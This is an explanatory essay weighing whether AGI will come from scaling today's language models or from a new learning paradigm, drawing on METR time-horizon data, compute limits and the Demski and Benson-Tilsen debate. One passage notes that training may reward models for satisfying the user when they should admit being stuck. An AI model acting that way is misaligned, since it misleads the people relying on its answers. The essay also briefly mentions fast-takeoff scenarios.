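# Will AGI come soon from the current AI paradigm or from a new one? The two views and how to weigh them

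## The question and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, including learning work that is new to it. Many people who build or study AI expect it within about ten years, but they do not all expect it from the same source. Some think that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will get there with more computing power and the kind of improvement they have had so far. Others think these models lack something that more of the same will not supply, and that a different kind of learning system could arrive soon and supply it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, call the question whether existing methods will suffice "arguably the central disagreement in AGI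 forecasting". (Language models did most of the drafting of that review; its human authors directed, checked and revised the text.)

The review separates two questions. The first is whether a model's prediction error will keep falling as developers add ever more data and computing power, following the regularities called scaling laws. The second is whether those gains, if they continue, will add up to general intelligence. Someone can answer yes to the first and no to the second.

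### How developers build today's models

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of values called weights. Training adjusts these weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the network predicts what comes next in an enormous body of mostly human-written text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm called stochastic gradient descent changes the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. To predict text well, the network has to learn grammar, facts, styles and a good deal of reasoning.

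Two further stages follow pretraining. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate with fellow AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski describes what each one added. He argues that pretraining alone produces a model that can, at best, do whatever humans can produce a lot of data for. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turned the raw text predictor into a chatbot in 2022, raises that limit. People judge which of several answers is better, a scoring component learns to mimic their judgments, and the developer trains the model towards answers that score well. The limit is now people's ability to recognise a good answer, which usually exceeds their ability to write one. In practice the limit is lower, because the scoring component learns human judgment only in part and the people giving feedback often work fast.

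The third stage began with the "reasoning models" of 2024, which were trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR uses tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or a program that must pass a set of tests. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and training makes it more likely to reason in ways that have led to correct answers. No person has to judge each attempt, so the supply of training material no longer depends on what people have written down. The models are trained this way only on checkable tasks, though Demski notes that they also do better on many others.

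In *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write that over the past year, training after general pretraining has started to match and overtake pretraining in the amount of computing it uses. When the trained model is in use, developers also give it more time to reason, tools such as a code interpreter, and a way to retrieve relevant documents.

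The developer freezes the model's weights before release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that a deployed model learns nothing from its conversations with users and changes only when the developer trains a new version in a separate phase and swaps it in. The model does have in-context learning, which *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) defines as the ability to adapt its behaviour to examples in front of it without changing its parameters (another word for weights). For example, a user can paste in the manual for an obscure machine and get sensible answers about it, but the model won't have that information in a new conversation unless a person or program saved notes and loads them back in.

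A new employee, by contrast, is worth more after six months than after a week because the experience accumulates. The usual name for this ability in an AI system is continual learning, which means lasting, cumulative learning from experience after deployment. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) write in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field largely treats it as a problem of context management, or choosing what to include in a model's input.

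The current paradigm is the whole recipe of pretraining a large neural network on human-made data, tuning it with feedback and reinforcement learning, and normally keeping its weights fixed after deployment.

### AGI and timelines

Writers on the subject set different thresholds for AGI. Genewein and colleagues use the term for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Sarma and colleagues mean systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. The definition at the head of this section requires the ability to do nearly all intellectual work, and it explicitly includes learning new work. A system that could do every task on a long list of office jobs when released, but could not learn an unlisted job over half a year, might meet a definition based on measured task performance but would not meet this one. Such differences in definition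 can outweigh other disagreements. In one large survey of AI researchers, two wordings of the target produced median dates 69 years apart.

A person's timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AGI arrives. Someone with "short timelines" puts substantial probability on AGI arriving within about ten years, but may also put substantial probability on much later dates. The computer scientist and Turing Award laureate Yann LeCun wrote in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and added that the distribution has a long tail. Quoting only the first part makes him sound more confident than he is.

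### Two views and a third possibility

The sufficiency view holds that the current paradigm, with more scale and ordinary improvements, will reach AGI. The new-paradigm view holds that the current one will fall short but that a new one could reach AGI soon. A third possibility is that neither route produces AGI within the decade. Progress on language models might stall, and whatever replaces them might take thirty years to find.

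For any given period the chances add up simply:

P(AGI within ten years) = P(the current paradigm gets there first) + P(a new paradigm gets there first)

and what remains is the probability of the third possibility. Suppose three forecasters each give AGI within ten years a credence of 60% (a credence is just the probability a person gives to a claim). The first splits it into 50 points for the current paradigm and 10 for a new one. The second has the numbers the other way round, and the third gives 30 to each. All three have short timelines, and all three leave 40% for neither. They would still react very differently to the news that language models had stopped improving.

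Real people hold most of these positions. Sarma and colleagues use Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as their example of a "scaling maximalist". In January 2026, Amodei predicted that models would reach the level of Nobel laureates across several fields within one to two years. LeCun, in the other camp, holds that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world, grounding in the senses and the ability to plan.

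Demski is harder to place. Benson-Tilsen reports him as giving around a 50% chance to a fast, self-improving general intelligence by 2029, which is a higher bar than AGI. He does not base this estimate on scale alone. The first reasoning models persuaded him that the leading laboratories could change methods when one ran into diminishing returns. He also admits that his median varies from single-digit years to decades, depending on whom he has talked to lately.

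Benson-Tilsen puts much more weight on the third possibility. He argues that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through a very long and rich search, and that people have so far found few of them. As evidence against current systems, he cites their poor performance on truly novel tasks and their low sample efficiency (how much a system learns from a given amount of data or experience). Demski agrees that current systems have both shortcomings but disputes that they are fundamental, so the two can look at much the same failures and reach AGI timelines that differ by decades.

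Neither view implies a date by itself. Someone could believe that scale would be enough but that money or electricity will run out first. Someone else could believe that language models would reach AGI by 2045 but that a new paradigm will reach it ten years earlier. For this reason *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, an essay that sorts the possible courses of AI progress, treats the time until a better paradigm arrives as mostly independent of how well language models do. The third possibility also differs from a more common scepticism about economic effects. Sarma and colleagues describe "economic skeptics" who may well expect AGI soon and doubt only that it will transform the economy quickly.

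### How much of a change makes a new paradigm

The word "paradigm" has no clear boundary. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, in Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this by arranging the discoveries behind today's models as an evolutionary tree. Neural networks appear in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (a network with several layers) in 1967, and modern deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, around 2010. The transformer, the network design underlying current language models, followed in 2017, chat training in 2022, and reasoning in 2024. Current chatbots share a recent ancestor with one another, but only a distant one with other descendants of the early networks.

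Alexander then asks which ancestor AGI and language models will turn out to share. He expects AGI to use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. LeCun, on his reading, thinks the first AGIs may well come from within deep learning but not from language models, so for him the wrong turn is the transformer of 2017 or thereabouts. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, expects AGI to combine insights from deep learning with something else. "We need a new paradigm" therefore covers claims of very different size, and a claim that language models are a dead end does not by itself make AGI remote. (Alexander gives even an advance as big as these a one-in-four chance of arriving within three to five years.)

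The family tree fits LeCun's position better than Marcus's. Marcus proposes combining two approaches, and a tree of this kind has no good way to show two branches merging. This limitation matters because many proposals for what comes next are combinations.

Genewein and colleagues class changes such as near-unlimited context, working memory, continual learning and training for decision-making in interactive environments as "evolutions" of the current paradigm. True shifts, in their view, are more dramatic, for example completely novel architectures or optimisation procedures, and much harder to predict. They also say there is relatively broad consensus that the current recipe is insufficient for AGI. Given their distinction, this consensus concerns the recipe as it stands, so it is only weak evidence against the sufficiency view, which allows for ordinary improvements.

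But the line between an evolution of the current paradigm and a shift to a new one is blurry. Genewein and colleagues count these topics as evolutions because a very large research community already works on them with frontier-scale models, which can change while the method stays the same. Their examples also overlap. They mention explicit representations of world models as a possible shift, but discuss robust internal world models under the evolution of the current paradigm. They also discuss new sequence architectures there, including ones that would drop the transformer's attention mechanism.

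*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) divides the field differently, into three views. The reasoning-model view keeps the same underlying system as the scaling view but adds longer chains of thought and reinforcement learning. The world-model view holds that the underlying system has to change. Where the line is drawn affects how forecasts are judged. A forecaster who said in 2023 that scaling alone would never produce strong mathematical reasoning can claim that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) proved the point, while an opponent can reply that RLVR is just an ordinary thing to do with a language model.

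### A language model that keeps learning

The boundary between the current paradigm and a new one matters a great deal if a developer lets a language model's weights keep changing after release, so that it retains what it learns in a month of work. Researchers have already built prototypes. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a "sleep" method that Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research presented in October 2026. While awake, the model holds new information in fast, short-term components. During scheduled offline phases, when it takes no input, it first moves that information into long-term weights, using new parameters to avoid overwriting old knowledge, and then trains on material it has generated. The architecture stays fixed, and people set the training rules.

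Genewein and colleagues would still count a system with continual learning as part of the current paradigm, since they list continual learning among its evolutions. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives grounds for the opposite view in the discussion under his post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. A commenter suggested having a model learn something in context and then training it further on the result. Byrnes replied that if this worked, the continual learning would come from the surrounding code, which gathers data and runs gradient descent in a loop, and not from the imitation of human text in pretraining. Someone who defines the current paradigm by imitation of human data could therefore reasonably call such a system a new paradigm.

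There is no sharp step on the way there, either. Another commenter argued that stored context can have the same effect as updated weights on the next word a model produces. Byrnes disagrees, for reasons that bear on whether relying on stored context would work at all. *When Memories Get Good* describes a hypothetical halfway arrangement in which a model writes notes for itself as it works, and its successor inherits the notes, compresses them and carries on.

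Now put numbers on it. These are invented, but nothing turns on the exact values. A forecaster divides the next ten years as follows:

- 20% for AGI from a language model with fixed weights;
- 25% for AGI from a language model that gets weight updates after deployment;
- 15% for AGI from a system that learns in some quite different way;
- 40% for no AGI.

She gives the current paradigm 45% and a new one 15% if the second item counts as an evolution, but 20% and 40% if it counts as a new paradigm. Reclassifying the item lowers the current paradigm's share, given that AGI arrives in time, from three quarters to one third, even though she has learned nothing new about the world. Two people with her exact beliefs could therefore take opposite sides in a debate because they classify the item differently.

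Language models face the same problem when they forecast. *Value Leakage* (2026) reproduces a model's reasoning about the probability that AGI comes before 2035 and primarily through the current paradigm. At one point, the model puts the current paradigm's share at 60–70%, assuming AGI arrives by then. It also considers whether AGI from language models plus significant new components would be "primarily LLM scaling" or a paradigm shift, and the answer affects the estimate.

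From here on, "new paradigm" means a way of building AI whose central learning method differs from the current paradigm's and is not merely an addition to it. A pretrained language model with added weight updates, including those made by the "sleep" method, therefore belongs to the current paradigm as long as most of its ability still comes from pretraining and the tuning that follows. Longer contexts, better memory and more RLVR also belong to the current paradigm.

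Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience rather than from people, as they explain in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast episode from the investment firm Sequoia Capital. These agents would count as a new paradigm even if they shared neural networks and much of their mathematics with today's chatbots.

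The convention also ignores who invents a method. AI systems increasingly do AI research and development themselves (AI R&D automation), and language models might one day find the method that replaces them. AGI built with that method would still count for the new paradigm.

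## The case that the current paradigm suffices

People who think the current paradigm is enough start from measurements of how quickly language models have improved, and they ask sceptics what will stop the improvement short of AGI. They seldom claim to know what general intelligence consists of.

### How long a task a model can finish

The best-known measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the method starts from more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can check. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the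 chance of success to the length:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t))

Here t is the time a human expert needs, and a and b are numbers that METR fits separately for each model. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses one half, t = 2^(a/b). The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/b). If b is 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of two hours.

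A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and the model usually finishes them several times faster. The even odds of success apply across tasks of that length, not to each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The person in the comparison is a newcomer, something like a freelance contractor, because METR's tasks require no knowledge of a particular company or project.

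In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) lists the values that made METR's chart famous. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a time horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, the first reasoning model, o1, reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. The rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours in fourteen months is a little over four doublings, or about one every three and a half months. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January 2026 update, gives a similar rate of about tenfold a year. METR's older estimate was a doubling every seven months, or roughly threefold a year.

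By then METR was running out of hard enough tasks. It can measure the limit of a model's ability only if the model fails at some tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. METR's confidence interval for that model runs from 5 to 66 hours. Replacing the 12-hour estimate with those bounds gives a doubling time since o1 of anywhere from two to five months. When METR added a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

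*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes much longer tasks than before and some open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, though models do worse at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

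The trend's doubling time is better established than any single time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis allowing for error in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves changed much more, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

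*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) raises a different, statistical problem. Using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian dropped the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The jump from GPT-4 to o1 lies mostly in the easier stretch, so it probably looks more impressive on METR's chart than it was. Growth since o1 has been at least as fast and lies on the harder part of the scale, so this problem doesn't account for it.

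The research group Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, so it does not depend on one set of tasks. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together. The units are arbitrary, so the important figure is how fast scores rise. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, Epoch estimates a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024, while the rise on OpenAI's internal version of the index is 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

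Anthropic keeps a version too, and the slope there has risen. METR investigated the company for eleven weeks and found that its models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Whether this is a real acceleration depends on which models one counts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could reflect a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. The slope is steeper when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, but progress has not slowed on either reading.

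Nobody can tell from these curves where they will end. METR fits an exponential because it sees no slowing. It rejects a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, because the early part looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That choice is sensible, but for the same reason, a ceiling two years away would not yet be visible in the data.

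### Benchmarks and gaps

Even an unbroken trend would only concern tasks like METR's, which are cleaner than most paid work. The benchmarks-and-gaps argument tries to get from such tasks to real research in explicit steps. In a version from 2025 they run as follows:

1. Fix an endpoint short of AGI, namely AI systems that make research on algorithms go five times as fast as it would without any AI built after 2024. Full automation of research engineering (writing, running and monitoring experiments) would do it, if the systems also chose experiments as well as a middling researcher at an AI company.
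2. Take the benchmark closest to that work, RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems in machine learning, and estimate when models will saturate it, that is, score about as high as it can register. The 2025 version gave even odds for the end of that year.
3. List what still separates a model that saturates RE-Bench from the endpoint. The list has longer tasks, slower or vaguer feedback, large codebases, and the need to be much cheaper or faster than people. It leaves room for gaps nobody has thought of.
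4. Estimate how long each gap takes to cross at the recent pace, then adjust for growth in computing power and for the help that AI systems give along the way.
5. Add the time from the endpoint to AGI, perhaps a year.

The result was that the endpoint could quite plausibly arrive by the end of 2028. Most of the uncertainty is in step 4. To use invented but reasonable numbers, if a model that saturates the benchmark can handle 8-hour tasks and the endpoint requires 1,000-hour tasks, about half a year of one person's work, then task length must grow by a factor of 125, or about seven doublings. Closing that gap would take a little over two years at four months per doubling, or about four years at seven months.

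Benchmarks cover skills that someone can score, and developers can train towards whatever can be scored. Skills that nobody knows how to score stay on the list of gaps. Past progress on benchmarks is therefore a biased guide to future progress on gaps, making them look easier to close than they are. One critic, a professional programmer, observed in 2025 that the best models beat him on coding tests but still could not do his job for an hour without supervision. He found it hard to say what they lacked, and he thought this was to be expected, since anyone who could say it precisely could turn it into a benchmark.

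METR's results support his view, at least on the level of ability. AI agents perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an automatic check scores it. In the November update, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of the evaluations useful, as Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

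OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own, up from 23% in March. The 50% horizon on real work would therefore be a few hours, while the benchmark figure had passed 16 hours by May. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam concludes from data like these that the benchmark trend badly overstates what AI systems can do at work, and that the gap is growing.

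Of these two claims, slower growth in real-world horizons would weaken the argument far more than a constant gap, but it has less support so far. If real-world horizons stay at a fifth of benchmark horizons, then at a four-month doubling time they trail by nine months, which hardly matters to a forecast about the next decade. If they grow more slowly than benchmark horizons, the delay keeps growing. Naam's evidence for slower growth is his comparison at an 80% success rate, which covers only June to October. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have given the agents different tasks as the agents improved, which would distort the trend.

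Steven Byrnes raises a different objection, that RE-Bench problems mostly involve improving existing methods, and no one solves them by inventing a new way to learn. If AGI needs such an invention, automated engineers will speed up the less important part of AI research and leave the rest to people. Defenders answer that automated engineers would speed up invention too, by testing the many promising published ideas that nobody has had time to try at scale. They may be right, and AGI could then still come soon, but if it depended on such an invention, it would count in favor of the new-paradigm view.

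### Rising ceilings

Abram Demski offers a reason, beyond the curve itself, to expect the trend to continue. He started from a weaker argument. In his debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, he likened successive models to stages of schooling, from GPT-1 in 2018 at elementary-school level to Claude 3 Opus in 2024 at graduate level, and said it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that this is exactly where one should expect the models to stall, because they learn from what people have written. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had put it.

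He repaired the argument by pointing out that each new training method had raised the limit set by the one before. With RLVR, the limit is what a computer can check, and computers can check performance well beyond the human level, so the objection about human data is now weaker. He expects the labs to add more methods, as they did in 2022 and 2024.

He then describes two limits that further methods might reach. The deductive closure of human knowledge is everything that follows from what people already know, taken together. The inductive closure adds the general rules that a system could infer from known cases, then whatever follows from those rules, and so on. He has some evidence that models can do a little of this rule inference. In one experiment, researchers trained a model only on the inputs and outputs of an unspecified function, and it could sometimes write out the function's code.

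The events of late 2024 fit his account well. That November the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever suggested that enlarging models alone no longer brought proportional gains, and news reports described similar slowdowns at Google and Anthropic. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that, according to TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, beat earlier records on several hard benchmarks, often by more than ten percentage points. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the gains of 2025 came largely without larger training runs and were most striking in fields where answers are easy to verify.

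*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compared people with models that had to answer without writing out a chain of thought ("CoT"), using 43 benchmarks. Without it, recent models such as GPT-5.5 have a 50% horizon of about three minutes, and that horizon has doubled only about once a year since 2019. The questions differ from METR's tasks, so the two horizons are not directly comparable. Still, the contrast suggests that much of the fast growth in METR's horizon comes from models reasoning at length and using tools, and that the underlying network improves more slowly. This supports Demski's claim that a new training method can raise the limit a long way, but it also means the trend depends heavily on one method, reinforcement learning.

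However, a high ceiling on what models could do does not by itself mean that they will reach it. Demski concedes that current models fall short of the deductive closure. When he asked them about textbook category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, he found no flaw in their explanations, but they made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply the same ideas in a slightly new way. (He had not yet tried this with reasoning models.) Models have mastered many tasks but remain weak at truly novel ones, and Benson-Tilsen asks what justifies concluding from their successes that they will soon master novel tasks too.

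He compares it to watching carriages go from one horse to two, four and eight, and inferring that a team of horses will soon pull a skyscraper. People did build far more powerful vehicles, but they needed other technologies. He also thinks most people see language models' fluent conversation as evidence that the models are more intelligent than anyone expected, and overlook that it is equally evidence that fluent conversation takes less intelligence than anyone expected.

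Demski answers that some failures may come from training that rewards a model for satisfying the user when it should admit that it is stuck, and that better training could remove them. Others may shrink as models grow. He also thinks that getting better at proving theorems will at some point require a model to invent new abstractions as it reasons, so ordinary training would develop the skill Benson-Tilsen asks for. These ideas are plausible, and Demski presents them only as hypotheses. Benson-Tilsen replies that forecasting AGI within a few years requires something like a working proof of concept for its core, and he sees none.

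By the end, Demski had lowered his probability of an intelligence explosion before 2030 from 50% to about 30%. New training methods have arrived about once every two years, so he expected people to produce only one or two more before AI assistants make researchers much more productive. For an explosion before 2030, either those one or two methods must be enough, or scaling must be enough before the money runs out.

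### The record of failed predictions

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario, thinks the burden of proof is on those who say a new paradigm is needed. Experts have repeatedly declared that language models could not do some particular thing because of their design, and that it would take a new paradigm. A year or two later, language models were doing it. When someone now proposes a distinction that language models supposedly cannot cross, such as the one between using old concepts and forming new ones, Kokotajlo asks whether it is a matter of degree. If it is, he asks how to measure it and whether models have already been making progress. If they have not, he asks whether something other than a fundamental barrier could explain why.

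Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, describes the same pattern in test results. Until about a decade ago, it was easy to name simple things that people could do and AI systems could not, such as recognising an object in a picture or resolving an ambiguous sentence. Since then, AI has caught up on the old tests, and researchers struggle to design new ones that stay difficult for long. Tests used to compare specialised programs with ordinary people, but now they compare general-purpose models with experts. He does not think flaws in the tests can explain this progress, because practical uses of AI have grown at the same time.

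The record of failed predictions is good evidence that sceptics judge barriers badly, but weaker evidence that no barrier exists. People who collect such predictions remember the ones that failed. A claim such as "language models will never do original science" also cannot fail until the day they do it, so the claims not yet disproved at any moment are the ones about hard tasks. One critic of Kokotajlo gives the example of search engines, which let anyone call up a fine poem with a few keystrokes. Someone who did not know where the poem came from might have concluded that computers had learned to write poetry. A surprising result therefore shows that the observer's model of the machine was wrong, but the model could be corrected in more than one way.

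Demski worries about the opposite error. It is always possible to redefine creativity as whatever machines have not yet managed. The remedy for both problems is to say in advance what would count, and some participants in the debate did. Benson-Tilsen predicted that for the next few years language models would not produce many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own, would not do insightful science unaided, and would not match the models of 2025 with 300 times less training data. (He later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times.)

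A commenter on the debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued in 2025 that language models were bad at agency, or getting things done over many steps, citing a Claude model's hopeless attempt to run a vending-machine business and its slow progress through a Pokémon game. He also said he would change his mind if time horizons on realistic software tasks passed 8 to 16 hours. Horizons on METR's suite passed that mark within a year. Whether that meets his condition depends on whether METR's tasks count as realistic, which is part of the dispute over clean benchmarks and messy work.

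### Shortcomings nobody has listed

Mateusz, who attended a live round of the debate, argued that having a plausible remedy for every known limitation of language models would not justify a confident forecast that they will reach AGI, because we should expect other limitations that no one has yet described. He borrowed the point from arguments about AI safety, where an optimist who can answer every danger the pessimist names should still expect some that neither has thought of. On this view, a confident forecast would need a general theory of intelligence that covers both the known and unknown limitations.

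Demski replies that a single miss in AI safety may be fatal, whereas a failed attempt in capability research wastes some time and money. Capability researchers can retry without limit, so they need no general theory and can keep fixing problems as they appear.

He is right that researchers can retry without limit, but this shows only that they will finish eventually, not when, and only if the current paradigm can fix every shortcoming. Suppose laboratories remove one major shortcoming every two years, about the rate at which Demski thinks they have introduced new training methods. The work would take six years if three shortcomings remain and twenty if ten remain. With ten, the current paradigm could be sufficient and AGI would still not arrive within the decade. Nobody knows how many remain, and we can't infer the number from the shortcomings already removed.

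Demski's second reply is that language models need not overcome all their limitations. They only need the abilities that speed up AI research, after which they can work on the remaining limitations themselves. If so, the number of shortcomings would be a weaker guide to when AGI will arrive. Benson-Tilsen accepts that language models will speed up research, but doubts they will speed up the parts that matter by much more than a factor of two, because he thinks the missing ideas are of a kind that most researchers never have.

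### How long the growth can last

The trends depended on money and computing power, both of which are limited. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that reinforcement learning in particular scales very inefficiently. In pretraining, the network gets a correction after every word it predicts, but in RLVR it may write thousands of words before it gets a single mark, right or wrong, which carries at most one bit of information. The developer also has to pay for generating all those words. Another equally large improvement may therefore require an enormous increase in computing power.

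For a while this did not matter much, because spending on reinforcement learning started from almost nothing. A laboratory that puts 1% of its training budget into reinforcement learning can multiply that spending fifty times without building a new data centre, but one that already puts in half can at most double it before the whole budget has to grow. For this reason *METR Time Horizons* expects the tenfold annual growth in horizons to fall back to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of spending. Genewein and colleagues report that training after pretraining has already caught up with pretraining, so the period when laboratories could expand it rapidly without a larger total budget should be over or nearly over.

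The slowdown is not yet visible. METR's November results on checkable tasks still follow an exponential, and the capability indices have kept their slope or steepened. Laboratories may have found more efficient methods, which they have every incentive to do, but this does not let us predict when the next discovery will come. Extrapolating the trend past the point where its known causes run out relies on a guess that new causes will appear.

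The total budget cannot keep growing at the present rate either. Demski cites Vladimir Nesov's estimate that the raw computing power of the largest training systems grows about 3.55-fold a year, or 160-fold in four years. If a training system costs $5 billion and chips deliver four times as much computing per dollar four years later, a system 160 times as powerful would still cost $200 billion. According to the estimate Demski used in 2025, growth may begin to slow after 2028 and cannot continue beyond 2030 without something quite extreme, because there would not be enough money, electricity or construction time.

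Progress would continue even if computing power grew more slowly. Suppose capability rises with the logarithm of computing power, and growth in computing falls from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year. Progress from computing would then be about a quarter as fast, and if nothing else contributed, a four-month doubling time would become fifteen months. But other factors do contribute. METR is confident that the recent acceleration at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training compute, as The Indian Express reports, and attributes most of it to AI systems helping with the research.

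Demski never relied on computing alone. He says that if a further 568-fold increase in computing by July 2030 were the only change, he would put no more than 10% on superintelligence by then. But the limit on computing still shapes his timeline. If 2030 passes without a dramatic result, he expects the chance of superintelligence in each later year to drop sharply, partly because resources will be growing more slowly and partly because so much spending without success would be evidence against deep learning.

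## The case that a new paradigm is needed

The current paradigm could fall short of AGI even if the curves on METR's chart keep rising for years. Steven Byrnes argues this with an analogy to chess engines. In a June 2026 note added to his essay *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he wrote that he regretted the word "plateau". The leading chess engine, Stockfish, has not plateaued. Its 2026 version easily beats the 2024 version, which easily beats the 2023 version, but no version will take over the world. On this view, language models may likewise keep improving at some things while staying bad at others, including some that AGI requires.

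Put this way, the view is hard to refute, because no amount of progress counts against it until its proponents specify which abilities the current paradigm won't reach. Several critics have done so, but they disagree with one another almost as much as they disagree with those who think the current paradigm is sufficient.

### Many missing ideas

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas that nobody has found yet. He distinguishes between copying a concept and working it out for oneself, which he calls having the idea "originarily". A small child, he says, largely works out for herself what a chair is and then attaches the word to it. She has the concept originarily even though other people had it before her. He argues that language models get their concepts from text in which people have already done this work, and that the models can combine those concepts in new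 ways but do not reshape them when an unfamiliar problem calls for it.

Benson-Tilsen argues that human text leaves out most of the thinking behind it, so a network could predict the text well without learning how people think. A mathematician publishes a clean proof without the false starts, the half-formed ideas and the small habits that helped her decide which ones to drop. George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard did write about how mathematicians work, but they were exceptions, and nobody can introspect far enough to record most of their thinking. Benson-Tilsen also argues that evolution had a richer training signal. If a genetic change subtly alters the brain and helps only after twenty years, selection still favours it, whereas AI training mostly optimises for single, short tasks.

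RLVR weakens the first of these points, since a model trained this way makes its own false starts and learns from them. It does less to weaken the second, because each attempt is still a single task, which is much shorter than a childhood.

Abram Demski agrees that written work is a poor record of thought. He expects, however, that the missing processes are within reach of near-term models and leave enough of a trace in near-term training data. He and Benson-Tilsen traced much of their disagreement to this question. Demski thinks models already have a little of the ability in question, citing the experiment in which a model worked out the code of an unspecified function. Benson-Tilsen replied that the model already had the pieces and merely learned which of them a label referred to. This sounded to Demski like the redefining of creativity he worries about.

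Benson-Tilsen's interpretation of that experiment seems fair, because the model had seen many short functions in training. But nobody can yet measure to what extent a concept is a system's own. Demski asked whether a benchmark of new analogies could measure this. Without some such test, the two could keep interpreting every result differently.

### One simple algorithm

Byrnes also thinks that language models lack something essential, but he expects it to be fairly simple. The human cortex consists of around a hundred million repeating units with much the same layered structure, and Byrnes takes it to be more or less one learning algorithm, which starts from random settings and learns nearly everything during life. The design can only be so complex, because it has to fit in the genome and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet with the same unmodified design, people went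 on to invent farming, science, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the African savannah.

Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* revives a scenario that AI safety researchers often discussed a decade or two ago. In it, a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. Most safety researchers now regard this as extremely unlikely or already falsified. He is much closer to believing it, and a simple core of intelligence would make it possible.

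The argument from the genome shows that a compact design for general intelligence exists, but not that language models lack one. The transformer and gradient descent can also be described in a few pages, and some researchers think that neural networks have already captured much of what the cortex does. Byrnes therefore needs a separate reason to think that the brain's algorithm differs in an important way from that of language models. His reason is largely that he doubts language models can keep learning as people do.

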